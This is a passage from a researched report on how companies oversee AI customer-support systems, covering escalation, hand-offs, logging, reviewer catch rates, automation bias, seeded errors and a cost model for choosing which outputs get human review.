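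Wang and colleagues studied a mixture of escalation and monitoring. In August 2024, Alibaba randomly assigned 647 support workers either to handle all their chats themselves or to supervise an AI agent on some standard requests. An algorithm monitored the AI's chats for problems, and workers could also step in unprompted. The AI agent handled 11,069 chats and finished only 35% of them without human help. The researchers compared each group of chats with similar ones that people had handled from the start. Ratings are on a five-point scale, and repeat contacts are customers who returned with the same problem within seven days.

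| Why a person took over | Share of AI chats | Change in length | Change in customer rating | Change in repeat contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request exceeded the AI's abilities | 44.1% | +19.1% | Not significant | Not significant |
| The algorithm detected frustration or doubt | 8.6% | +40.8% | −0.93 | +6 percentage points |
| The worker chose to step in | 12.3% | +9.5% | −0.52 | −3.2 percentage points (weak evidence) |
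| Nobody took over | 35.0% | −64.6% | −0.86 | Not significant |

The algorithm tended to report frustration late in the chat. Workers who then took over replied more slowly, sent fewer messages and asked for less information than in the other escalated chats. Wang and colleagues suggest that these workers saw little chance of a recovery by then. An earlier takeover may help, but the experiment did not randomise the timing, and customers who became angry may have had harder problems to begin with. Ratings also fell when the AI finished the chat alone, but repeat contacts did not change significantly, so some customers may simply have disliked its style. The experiment used a 2024 system, and a current one might finish more chats.

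### What a hand-off must carry

An employee who takes over from the system needs to see the conversation, the actions the system has already taken and the reason it stopped. Otherwise, the customer has to explain everything again, and the employee might pay a refund twice.

*AI-Human Collaboration in Support*, a guide from Intercom, which sells the support bot Fin, recommends an escalation note in five parts: the request, the information collected, the findings, the reason for escalating and a suggested next step. In its example, a customer wants a refund on a $299 invoice that is 34 days old, but the policy allows only 30 days. Because the customer has an expensive plan, the note suggests consulting the account manager before refusing. The guide contrasts this with a note that records only that the customer wanted help with their account.

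A note about the headphones might state that the customer wants $60, that she posted the parcel on day 12, that the warehouse has not recorded it and that no payment has gone out. It should also include anything the bot has promised her, because an employee who does not know that the bot promised the money by Friday may tell her something different.

In Wu and colleagues' system, the employee's screen shows the customer's question, the relevant conversation, the AI's attempted reply and the evidence it retrieved. *AI to human handoff*, a guide from the communications software company Twilio, describes how to pass the conversation to an employee with an AI-written summary, without ending the call or chat. Intercom's bot also writes a summary by default. These summaries save reading time but, like any other AI text, can contain false claims. The list of completed actions should therefore come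 directly from the payment and ticketing systems, and the employee should be able to open the full conversation.

### Letting the customer ask for a person

The customer can trigger the hand-off with a button or a typed request, and the employee sees the same information as in any other escalated case. This helps when the customer can tell that something is wrong, such as when the bot keeps repeating itself. It doesn't help the shopper who believes a false returns period and keeps her headphones. If no employee responds, the customer is worse off than if there were no button, because she stops looking for another way to reach the company.

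Some systems add steps between a customer's request for a person and the transfer to an employee. Intercom lets companies set its bot to collect more information first, and the bot may try another answer while doing so. Intercom reports that this raised resolutions and customer satisfaction in its own tests. In the system Wu and colleagues built, fixed rules determine whether a request for a person leads to a transfer, based on the state of the conversation. An extra question can spare the customer a wait, but repeated questions effectively deny the request. In some places and for some decisions, the law gives people a right to human involvement.

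### Sampling after sending, and the log it needs

With sampling after sending, an employee reads a random share of finished conversations. No customer is waiting, so she has time to compare each reply with the policy and the payment record. If she finds an error, the company sends the customer a correction and, if a document caused the error, changes the document. If nobody reads the sample, replies keep going out as before and nothing alerts the company.

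A 2% sample of the retailer's replies contains 200 a week. On average, it would include six of the 300 wrong replies, and the other 294 customers would be left with wrong answers. Sampling is much better at catching repeated errors. If 180 replies on Monday contain the outdated returns period, the chance that a 2% sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.98¹⁸⁰, or about 97%. An employee who knows the new policy could then correct the document on Tuesday and search the log for everyone affected.

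That search requires a detailed log. For each request, the system that Wu and colleagues describe records how it classified the message, which rules applied, the score it gave each document and the rationale for its final choice. The rationale is useful but weaker evidence than the rest, because a model can write a plausible explanation that doesn't reflect how it reached the answer. For approvals, Cloudflare's sample program stores the decision, who made it, when they made it and an optional reason.

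The retailer should also log the model's version, its instructions, each document it used, the original draft, the text that went out and the payment system's response to every command. If the log held only the final text, nobody could tell whether the AI or the employee had introduced an error.

### Marketing copy can wait

Unlike a chat reply, which is due in seconds and usually has one reader, a promotional email can wait until tomorrow and may have thousands. Suppose the retailer sends one to 50,000 customers and an employee spends an hour checking it, which costs $30. The check costs 0.06 cents per reader, compared with $1 for a chat reply. If the email wrongly promises a discount and 1% of readers claim it at $20 each, the mistake costs $10,000. Checking the text once against the price list and the terms of the offer is easily worth the hour. If the reviewer is away, the campaign starts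 late, which is usually harmless.

Approval should apply to one exact version of the output. After a retailer approves an email, a price in it can change, or software can rewrite it for each of 50,000 readers, producing texts that nobody has seen. The retailer can avoid both problems by approving a template and letting software insert only names and prices from its database.

*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) reproduces the activity log of an agent that writes company emails. The agent generated an email, created an approval task and waited. The reviewer asked for a different event date, and the agent started a new draft. The log also shows two weaknesses. The agent sent the task to whoever had requested the email, so approval did not guarantee that a second person had checked it. And a language model determined when to request approval. A fixed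 rule that blocks sending until someone approves would be safer, because it does not depend on a model's judgement.

### How Airbnb collected corrections from its staff

When an employee rewrites a bad draft, the customer gets a better answer, but the system may repeat the mistake. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Airbnb used its employees' corrections to retrain a system that suggests replies. The "agent" in the title is the human support agent.

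For each case, the system searched Airbnb's policies, guides and past cases and showed the employee two suggested replies in random order. The employee gave four kinds of feedback while serving the customer:

- which reply was better, and by how much
- whether they would use it, with a written reason
- whether each document behind the reply was relevant
- which information was missing

Forty employees who served customers in the United States labelled more than 5,000 cases, about 11 per person each day. They used a messaging channel where replies were due within hours, and they remained about as productive as colleagues who did no labelling.

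People and a language model then checked the feedback against what employees had done, looking for contradictions such as an employee preferring one reply but sending the other. Automatic filtering removed 14.3% of the examples before Airbnb retrained the search models and 34.5% before it retrained the model that writes replies.

Previously, employees labelled old cases in spreadsheets and a separate labelling tool, and an update took three months. The new process cut that to weeks. The table compares the original system with versions trained on the two kinds of feedback. All scores run from 0 to 1.

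| Measure | Original system | Trained on labels from old cases | Trained on live feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the top eight documents that were relevant | 0.357 | 0.394 | 0.410 |
| Helpfulness of replies | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Correctness of replies | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

Employees also adopted the suggestions 4.5% more often. But the older labelling method also produced more than half of the improvement in correctness, so the larger benefit of live feedback may be speed. Even the best version produced replies that an employee needed to correct.

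Employees' preferences are also an imperfect guide to what is right. In a separate test, training on their stronger preferences raised helpfulness from 0.694 to 0.766 but made the citations less accurate. When Zhao and colleagues kept only the replies that employees had also chosen to use, citation accuracy rose above its original level, while helpfulness fell to 0.718.

The labelling would be too slow for live chat, since each of the four steps typically took one to two minutes. Zhao and colleagues tested whether employees could do it after the conversation instead, using about 2,000 cases. The delay made little difference to three of the steps, but for missing information, agreement between the employees' labels and the reviewers' fell from 76.5% to 63.9%, perhaps because employees had forgotten what they had looked up. The researchers recommend recording missing information immediately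 where the channel allows a short delay, and leaving the other three steps until the customer has an answer.

Wu and colleagues collect similar labels, but only when the AI passes a case to an employee. Airbnb's employees saw every suggestion before a customer did, so they could also correct mistakes that the AI was confident about and would never have escalated. The pilot was short and covered only English. Zhao and colleagues leave the effects on customer satisfaction and resolution times to future work, and warn that employees may tire of labelling.

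## Do reviewers catch the errors, and what helps them?

An employee who reviews every draft protects customers only from the errors she corrects. Her catch rate is the share of material errors she finds and fixes. At the invented retailer, 300 of the week's 10,000 drafts contain a material error. If employees catch a third of them, 200 still reach customers, compared with 60 if they catch 80%.

| Catch rate | Wrong replies to ordinary questions | Wrong replies on refunds and account changes | Expected weekly loss |
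|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 270 | 30 | $11,400 |
| One third | 180 | 20 | $7,600 |
| 80% | 54 | 6 | $2,280 |

In studies, human reviewers caught between one third and 90% of errors, depending on who was checking, what they could compare the text with and how obvious the errors were.

### Physicians checking AI drafts

The closest test of having a person approve AI drafts before they are sent comes from medicine. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. The physicians could edit each draft before sending it to a fictitious patient.

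Four drafts contained a significant error. One misspelled a medicine's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses in reply to a message about a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes.

According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error. On average, they missed two thirds of the four faulty drafts, and only one physician corrected all four. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* adds that 35% to 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited, and that only five physicians noticed the problem in the reply about the child.

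At least 65% missed each error and at most 45% sent the draft untouched, so at least 20% must have edited the draft and left the error in. A company therefore can't measure how often its employees catch errors by counting how often they change drafts. Some of the edits in the live trials that Guo and colleagues reviewed may only have shortened the text or changed its tone.

In a survey after the exercise, 90% of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy, 75% safe to use and 70% accurate. A support desk that asks its reviewers whether the AI is reliable could get equally favourable answers while most of the AI's errors reach customers.

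The sample of 20 physicians was small. If 13 of 20 miss an error, the true miss rate among similar physicians could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 82%. The exercise was also a simulation, so the physicians may have read less carefully than they do at work because no real patient was at risk, although they may also have had fewer interruptions. The experiment cannot show whether the AI drafts made the replies worse, because no comparison group wrote replies without them.

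A returns desk could have a higher or lower catch rate than a clinic. Checking a return date against a 14-day limit is much easier than recognising a medical emergency in a parent's message. But people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, and 3% of the retailer's drafts were faulty, compared with 22% of those the physicians reviewed.

### Checking answers outside one's own knowledge

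A new employee may have to review a reply about a warranty law or a technical fault she does not understand. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, ran two experiments on people in roughly this position. The questions, each with two possible answers, covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. The AI was right 75% of the time.

In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each. They gave an answer and their confidence in it, questioned a chatbot for as long as they liked, and then answered again. Half of them read AI-written arguments for both answers before the conversation. On their own, participants were right 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. After talking to the chatbot they were right 71% of the time, but they would have scored 75% by accepting every AI answer.

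Each participant had one question on which the AI's initial answer was wrong, for a total of 192 cases. Participants reached the right answer in 72 of them, a catch rate of about 38%. In 20 of those 72, the chatbot itself switched to the right answer during the conversation. In most of the others, participants succeeded by drawing out contradictions or combining what they learned from several questions. The overall score implies that participants failed to reach the right answer in about 18% of the cases where the AI had been right, so reviewers can also introduce errors.

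The second experiment gave people more time and outside sources. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, participants stated their initial confidence, read the AI's answer and reasoning, and then researched it online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of AI-written questions to guide their research. All participants knew the AI was usually but not always right.

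The group with the list finished with 73% accuracy and the group without it with 74%, so neither did better than the AI. A separate group of ten, who researched the questions without seeing any AI answer, scored 73%. Research made participants more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that finding support for one of the AI's claims may have made participants surer of its conclusion too. At the retailer, an employee might confirm that a draft has the right product, price and order number and then trust its refund decision, which depends on a date she has not checked.

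These results probably understate what experienced support staff can do, because the participants had little relevant knowledge, while support staff should know the returns policy. The results are a better guide to unfamiliar topics, where a company may be most tempted to rely on the AI for expertise that its reviewers lack.

### Dictated notes, where review worked

Review has done much better in a different medical task. Human checking reduced the share of notes with at least one clinically significant error from 63.6% to 7.8%, according to *For the record*, a review by O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) of software that writes up medical consultations. The figures come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* by Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018).

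Zhou and colleagues studied 217 notes that 144 physicians dictated in 2016. Speech recognition software transcribed each recording, a professional transcriptionist edited the text, and the physician reviewed and signed it. The researchers made their own careful transcript of each recording and compared the text from each stage with it. They counted an error as clinically significant if it could plausibly affect the patient's care, directly or through billing or legal proceedings.

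| Version of the note | All errors | Clinically significant errors | Notes with at least one significant error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition software | 8,161 | 468 | 63.6% |
| After the transcriptionist | 461 | 41 | 14.7% |
| After the physician signed | 328 | 21 | 7.8% |

Edits by professional transcriptionists cut the number of significant errors by 91%, and the physicians' review roughly halved what was left. So the often-quoted fall from 63.6% to 7.8% took two reviews by different people, and the transcriptionists achieved most of it.

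The transcriptionists had several advantages over someone who approves AI drafts. Editing was their job, and they could check the text against the recording. The software also made more than seven errors per 100 words, many of them obvious, such as "cereal" for "serial", so the text clearly needed editing. A language model's errors, however, appear in grammatical, confident-sounding sentences. The physicians who signed the notes were more like the retailer's employees, because they received clean text with most of the errors already removed.

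Some of those physicians may hardly have read what they signed. When transcriptionists cannot make out a word, they type a row of question marks and leave a blank for the physician to fill in. Zhou and colleagues found 16 signed notes that still contained these marks, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and to pay too little attention to information that contradicts it. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed decades of research and concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners and that training and instructions do not prevent it. They also found that people monitor automation less closely when other tasks compete for their attention, which applies to a reviewer who answers the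 phone between drafts. Automation bias can also make people overlook a problem because the system gave no warning, so a judge model that flags some drafts might make employees less careful with the rest.

Reliable systems make this worse. A person who has read 50 correct drafts in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be correct. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians in their study may have become less vigilant because most drafts contained no error.

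Rarity also makes things easier to miss, an effect psychologists have studied mostly in visual search. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) varied how often a target appeared in the images people searched. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Radiologists and airport security officers show the same effect.

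*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways rarity could produce these misses. People may demand more evidence before they call something a target, or they may stop searching sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of research on baggage X-rays, supports the second explanation, since people looked at fewer objects in each image when targets were rare. Reading a reply about headphones differs from searching an X-ray, so the exact percentages may not carry over. But a reviewer who rarely finds an error also has less reason to look up the order record before accepting the next draft.

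A better model may therefore reduce the errors that customers see by less than the retailer expects. Suppose a new model writes 100 wrong drafts a week instead of 300, but reviewers catch 50% of them instead of 80% because errors have become rarer. Customers would then receive 50 wrong replies a week instead of 60, a drop of only a sixth, although the model makes two thirds fewer mistakes.

Time pressure limits what even a willing reviewer can do. Zhou and colleagues write that clinicians are under pressure to spend less time on documentation and often review their notes only superficially. At the retailer, a two-minute check is long enough to read the draft and open one record. If the employee has to consult the policy, the order and the payment system, she will probably skip something when the queue is long.

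Omissions are especially hard to catch because nothing on the page looks wrong. If a draft tells a customer that she can return her headphones within 14 days but leaves out that the box must be unopened, the employee has to remember the condition to notice that it's missing. O'Kane and colleagues report invented content in 1.47% of the sentences in AI-written medical notes, while the notes left out relevant information from 3.45% of the sentences in the conversation transcripts. In Zhou and colleagues' data, missing words made up 35% of all errors in the software's text and 41% of those in the signed notes.

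### Seeded errors

A company can measure its catch rate by planting mistakes in the review queue and counting how many its reviewers find. The planted mistakes may also make reviewers more alert. The best-known precedent is threat image projection, which many countries require in airport baggage screening. The software adds a picture of a gun or an explosive to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. If the screener spots it, the software displays a message saying it was artificial. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must take further training.

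*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planted targets improve detection. In the first experiment, 102 students searched for a T among L-like shapes. Only 10% of the 250 real displays contained a T. Mixing in 50 displays with planted targets, followed by feedback, made the students better at finding the real ones. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, 32 students found 68.0% of the real targets without planted ones and 75.6% with them.

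The gain depended on what the researchers planted. In an experiment with 160 students searching for both T and O, planting only one of the letters gave no benefit for the other. Eye tracking suggested that this was because planted targets drew the students' eyes towards similar shapes but did not make them inspect more of the display. If the retailer seeds only wrong refund amounts, its employees may get better at checking amounts but not at noticing an outdated policy. The retailer should therefore seed errors that copy the mistakes the desk finds when it samples sent replies, including omissions and false reports of payment.

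Other evidence is less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier series of seven attempts to help people find rare targets. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms, though Becker and colleagues saw no such increase. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known test cases did not improve detection over having two people screen, so seeding them looks like an alternative to a second reviewer rather than an improvement on one. None of these experiments involved reading text.

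Caruso and colleagues cite earlier studies in which feedback after every case made people miss more rare targets, probably because almost all of it confirmed that nothing had been wrong. The retailer could therefore give feedback only on seeded drafts.

Using seeded errors to keep reviewers alert is expensive. Becker and colleagues added one planted display for every five real ones in the first experiment and one for every three in the later ones. At the first rate, the retailer would add 2,000 faulty drafts a week, raising the share of faulty drafts in the queue from 3% to about 19%. The extra checks would cost $2,000 a week, not counting the work of writing the mistakes. Seeding only to measure the catch rate is far cheaper, since checking 50 seeded drafts costs $50. If employees find 40 of the 50 errors, the measured catch rate is 80%, and the true rate for errors of that kind is probably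 between 67% and 89%.

Software has to block every seeded draft, even if the employee accepts it, so that the deliberate error does not reach a customer. The retailer should also tell employees that the queue contains seeded errors. Otherwise they might discover the practice themselves and see it as a trap. Expecting errors may also make them read more carefully.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

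An employee could look at the order and decide whether to pay the refund before seeing what the AI proposes, so that the draft cannot influence her initial decision. Recchia and colleagues' experiments suggest that this may not be enough. Their participants always gave their own answer first, yet in the first experiment the probability they assigned to the AI's answer rose from 53% before the conversation to 81% after it. The participants knew little about the subjects, so changing their minds was often sensible. The experiments also had no group that saw the AI's answer first, so they cannot show whether answering first helped.

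The order matters less if software compares the two decisions. The employee records her decision, and a second employee looks at any case where it differs from the AI's. Suppose a person is right 73% of the time and the AI 75%, as in the second experiment, and their mistakes are unrelated. On questions with two possible answers, they would disagree in about 39% of cases, which would include 73% of the AI's errors. In practice the share of errors included would be lower, because people and the AI tend to get the same difficult questions wrong.

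This method loses most of the time the AI was meant to save, since the employee has to work out each claim herself. A blind decision might cost close to the $4 the retailer pays when a person handles a case, compared with $1 for checking a draft. For 1,000 refunds and account changes a week, the extra cost would be up to $3,000. The method may suit a small group of large refunds or a random share of cases, but would be wasteful for questions about opening hours.

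### Showing the source and the other side

A reviewer with the policy and the records on her screen can check a claim instead of judging whether it sounds right. The transcriptionists' results are the most favourable evidence for this, though Zhou and colleagues did not test how well the transcriptionists would have done without the recordings. Each recording was also a complete and independent account of what the physician had said, while a passage that the AI system selects is neither complete nor independent.

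In Recchia and colleagues' second experiment, participants searched the web freely and still became surer of wrong answers, so sources can also increase misplaced trust. The retailer could reduce that risk by showing the whole current policy, with its date, next to the order and payment records. If the extra reading adds 30 seconds to each check at the same hourly wage, reviewing 10,000 drafts would cost $2,500 more a week.

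Another option is to show the reviewer the case against the AI's answer. In the first of Recchia and colleagues' experiments, participants who read arguments for both sides were more accurate than the others when the AI was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for those without the arguments, but the difference was not statistically significant. They also moved less towards the AI's answer, and their confidence matched their accuracy less well. For a disputed refund, the screen could show the best reason to pay and the best reason to refuse. That doubles what the employee has to read, and for a simple question about delivery times the second argument would be artificial.

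### Fewer drafts and second readers

Giving reviewers fewer drafts might help if they miss errors because they are rushed, but the evidence for a limit is indirect. Parasuraman and Manzey's review links poor monitoring to competing tasks, and Biro and colleagues mention workload as a possible reason physicians missed errors. Extra time alone often fails. Becker and colleagues list several failed attempts to make people search more thoroughly, including a forced delay before they could answer and live feedback on which parts of the display they had not looked at. In Recchia and colleagues' second experiment, people became surer of wrong answers even with 20 minutes per question.

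Paying for accuracy did little in the same experiments. In the first, telling some participants about a possible £6 bonus had no significant effect. The bonus depended on how well their questioning strategy worked when an AI imitated it. In the second, a later group earned $15 for each correct answer and still became more confident in the AI's wrong answers.

Limiting volume may still be worthwhile because it gives employees time for other remedies, such as comparing three records, which they cannot do in two minutes. Reducing the retailer's pace from 30 drafts an hour to 20 would raise the weekly work from 333 hours to 500. At $30 an hour, that costs another $5,000 a week, or 50 cents per draft.

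A second reader costs about as much as the first. If two employees each caught a third of the errors and their misses were unrelated, together they would catch about 56% (1 − (2/3)²). The real figure is probably lower, because the two would often miss the same errors. Becker and colleagues report mixed evidence on whether a second reader helps people find rare targets. The physicians in Zhou and colleagues' study roughly halved the errors that the transcriptionists had left, but they had dictated the notes and so knew what the notes were meant to say, which the transcriptionists did not. The retailer would gain more from a second reader from the payments team than from another member of the support desk.

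### Checklists for what is missing

A checklist prompts the reviewer to look for what the draft omits. For a reply about a return, it might include the deadline, the condition of the goods, the amount, the payment method and what the customer should do next. Software can fill in some of these items from the records and leave the rest for the employee.

None of the studies above tested a fixed checklist for AI-written customer messages. The closest evidence comes from Recchia and colleagues' second experiment, which tested a list of AI-written research questions. The list did not help overall, and among the first 67 participants, accuracy was slightly lower with it (72%) than without it (74%). Experts judged that only about 40% of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. A short list that experienced employees write for one kind of request should be more relevant.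 If the AI writes a new list for each draft, it may omit the same condition from both the list and the reply.

The unfilled blanks in the signed medical notes suggest that marking a gap does not ensure that anyone fills it. Employees can also tick a box without looking. The retailer's software could block a reply until the employee has entered the relevant date or selected the policy clause that applies. A checklist of five items, at five seconds each, would add 69 hours a week across all 10,000 drafts, at a cost of about $2,080. Limiting the checklist to refunds and account changes would reduce the weekly cost to about $210.

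### Does review only shift the blame?

Some critics argue that a weak reviewer can be worse than none. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies and argues that people generally cannot provide the oversight these policies expect. The requirement then does harm by making a faulty system seem safe enough to adopt and letting the agencies and vendors behind it avoid responsibility.

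In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that a human operator can protect the reputation of a technical system by taking the blame for a failure over which the operator had little control. She compares the operator to the crumple zone of a car, which collapses to protect the people inside. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

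Both arguments apply to a support desk. At 30 drafts an hour, an employee at the retailer approves 240 in an eight-hour day. If one of them promises a refund that the policy excludes, the log records her name and the time of her decision, but not the old document in the search index, the return record missing from her screen or the pace her manager set. The manager can retrain her without fixing any of these three problems, and still tell customers that a person checks every reply.

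The best reply is that this argument applies to untested review, and a company can test its own. A catch rate of one third is poor, but it still spares 100 of the retailer's customers a wrong answer each week, and the transcriptionists show that people can do far better in suitable conditions. Green wants agencies to provide evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and to submit that evidence to public review. He does not propose removing people from every decision. Refund replies are also easier to test than many of the government decisions that concern him. The retailer can compare a reply with its policy and payment records the same day, whereas an official who assesses whether a defendant will commit another crime may not learn for years, if ever, whether the assessment was right.

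The reply holds only if the company acts on what it measures. A manager who needs the project to succeed could choose seeded errors that are easy to catch, or keep the system running after a bad result because a person is nominally in charge. To make this harder, the retailer can have someone outside the support desk choose the errors, and agree in advance on a catch rate below which the AI stops drafting refund replies. When an employee misses an error, the retailer can first assume that the screen, the workload or the documents caused it, and look at the employee only if colleagues in the same conditions catch errors that she misses.

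## Which outputs are worth a person's time?

A company can decide which kinds of output to review by comparing the cost of checking every output of a given kind with the losses those checks would prevent. At the invented retailer, each check costs $1. A check that stops a wrong reply about a refund saves $200, while one that stops a wrong answer to an ordinary question saves $20.

### When a check pays for itself

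Let p be the share of drafts in a class that contain a material error, h the catch rate, L the cost of an error that gets through and c the cost of a check. Without review, the company expects to lose pL on each draft. With review, it pays c for every draft and still loses p(1 − h)L to the errors that reviewers miss. Review is the cheaper option if c + p(1 − h)L < pL, which simplifies to:

phL > c

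A check is worthwhile when the error rate (p) times the catch rate (h) times the cost of an error exceeds the cost of the check (c). The break-even cost of an error is c ÷ (ph). At a 3% error rate and $1 a check, that is about $42 if reviewers catch 80% of errors and $100 if they catch a third. At either catch rate, checking is worthwhile for refunds and account changes, where an error costs $200, but not for ordinary replies, where an error costs $20.

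| | Ordinary questions | Refunds and account changes |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly cost of checking every draft | $9,000 | $1,000 |
| Loss prevented at an 80% catch rate | $4,320 | $4,800 |
| Loss prevented at a catch rate of one third | $1,800 | $2,000 |

With no review, errors cost the retailer $11,400 a week. If reviewers catch 80% of the errors in what they check, checking only refunds and account changes lowers the total cost of checks and remaining errors to $7,600. Checking everything raises the total to $12,280, which is more than with no review but far less than the $40,000 it would cost to have employees handle all 10,000 cases themselves.

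The rule also means that review costs more than it saves when the error rate is below c ÷ (hL). If reviewers catch 80% of errors, this threshold is about 0.6% for refunds and 6.3% for ordinary questions.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives an equivalent condition for software that reads financial documents, and concludes that no single confidence threshold suits every field on a form. It also lists complications that the simple rule omits, including delays and reviewers' own errors. At the retailer, if waiting for approval costs another 50 cents per reply in lost goodwill, the break-even cost at an 80% catch rate rises from $42 to about $63. If employees spoil 1% of the correct refund drafts, they add almost ten errors a week, at a cost of $1,940. That is about half the net benefit of reviewing refunds if reviewers catch 80% of errors,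 and more than the entire benefit if they catch a third.

A check can also take less than two minutes. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models checking as effort that can rise steeply with depth, because obvious errors are easy to find while deeper ones require recalculation or an expert. A ten-second glance costs the retailer about 8 cents, which is worth paying for ordinary questions if the glance catches at least 14% of the errors. A glance would have stopped DPD's poem about a useless chatbot, but probably not a wrong returns period in a polite, fluent reply.

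Customers may see just as many errors after a model improves. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who knows the true error rate and checks each draft for as long as the extra time is worthwhile. When the AI improves, this worker spends less time checking, and the share of drafts that go out with an error stays the same. Quality improves only once errors are so rare that checking is not worthwhile at all. In Lijo's example, a missed error wastes ten hours of work and a reviewer needs five minutes on average to find one, so checking stops being worthwhile when the error rate falls below about 0.85%.

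A worker who overestimates the AI's accuracy reviews its output faster and misses more errors. Lijo, an independent researcher, tested this with an AI reviewer that checked nine figures in each business brief. When Lijo told it that the error rate was a tenth of the true rate, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and passed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when given the true rate. The experiment did not involve human reviewers, but it is a reason to give them measured error rates for each type of output.

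### Where the average misleads

Few errors may actually cost close to the $20 average. If 999 of every 1,000 wrong replies cost $10 and the other costs $10,000, the average is almost $20. With 270 wrong answers to ordinary questions a week, the retailer would have a $10,000 error about once every four weeks.

Suppose all of these severe errors come from 90 weekly questions about product safety, such as whether to keep using headphones with a swollen battery. If reviewers catch 80% of the errors, checking those 90 drafts costs $90 a week and prevents an expected loss of about $2,160. The retailer should therefore treat safety questions as a separate class. Such a class is hard to recognise before the first serious accident, since a company has few past cases to learn from.

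Severe errors are not always rare. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) includes a study of 100 invented messages from cancer patients in which about 7% of the AI drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. A company may reasonably require a person to review replies to such messages whatever the calculation shows, because money cannot make up for an injury.

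The rule also treats each draft separately, so it undervalues a check that finds a repeated fault. Suppose, as in the earlier example of grouped errors, that the 9,000 ordinary questions depend on 90 documents, each with a 3% chance of being wrong in a given week. A wrong document produces 100 wrong replies and costs $2,000, so the expected loss is $60 per document. If an employee spends 15 minutes checking each document at the start of the week and catches 80% of the faults, the work costs $675 and prevents $4,320 in expected losses, so the documents are worth checking even though the individual replies are not.

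Another distortion arises when the customer bears the loss. A shopper who wrongly believes it is too late to return her headphones loses $60, and the retailer keeps the sale. Lijo notes that the cost of a missed error often falls on someone other than the worker who missed it. If the $20 covers only the retailer's own costs and customers lose another $30 on average, the full cost of an error is $50. Reviewing ordinary questions would then pay for itself if reviewers caught 80% of errors, but not if they caught only a third.

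When a company decides which outputs a person should review, it is sounder to count customers' losses as well as its own. Companies count only their own costs for other spending, but doing so here makes errors in their own favour look harmless. For example, the home-warranty company that refused to pay Robert Brown the $3,000 its AI had promised could record that error as almost free. A tribunal can also move the loss back to the company, as *Moffatt* shows.

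Damage to a company's reputation has little to do with what the individual customer lost. The poem DPD's chatbot wrote cost Ashley Beauchamp nothing. If one wrong reply in 10,000 goes viral and costs the retailer $100,000 in sales, it adds $10 to the average cost of an error, and reviewing ordinary questions still costs more than it saves. If the loss is $300,000, it adds $30, and review saves more than it costs when reviewers catch 80% of errors. The retailer is unlikely to know well how often a wrong reply will go viral or how much it will lose in sales. But many of the replies that spread online are rude or absurd, and a cheap filter or a glance can stop those without a two-minute check of every draft. Plausible errors can spread too, as happened when Cursor's support bot invented a device limit.

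### Sorting outputs by stakes

A company planning a new use of AI rarely has good figures for p, h and L, but it can still sort its outputs by severity, reversibility, reach and ease of detection. Severity is the harm that one error could do, including the worst plausible case. Reversibility is how far the company can undo that harm, and how soon it must act. Reach is the number of people who receive the same text. The harm from an error multiplies with reach, but the company has to check the text only once.

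Errors are easier to detect when a reviewer can compare the output with something reliable. Reviewers then catch more errors, and each check costs less. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which discusses AI in regulated firms, raises the possibility that the cost of checking limits deployment more than the frequency of errors does. If so, a buyer should ask a vendor whether the system can flag when it is likely to be wrong and whether anyone can trace its citations, rather than how accurate it is.

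The table applies the four properties to six outputs at the retailer.

| Output | Severity | Reversibility | Reach | Ease of detection | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer about delivery times | Low | A correction usually suffices | One customer | Easy with the carrier's data | Automated check, then sampling after sending |
| Product description on the website | Low to moderate | Easy to edit, but some customers may already have bought | Thousands | Easy with the manufacturer's specifications | One approval before publication |
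| Refund of $60 | Moderate | Possible until the bank processes it | One customer | Easy with the order and return records | Approval of the reply and the payment |
| Email offering a discount | Low per reader, high in total | Very limited after sending | 50,000 customers | Easy with the terms of the offer | Approval of the exact version |
| Advice about an overheating battery | Possible injury | None after an injury | One customer | Hard without technical knowledge | Approved safety text and immediate escalation |
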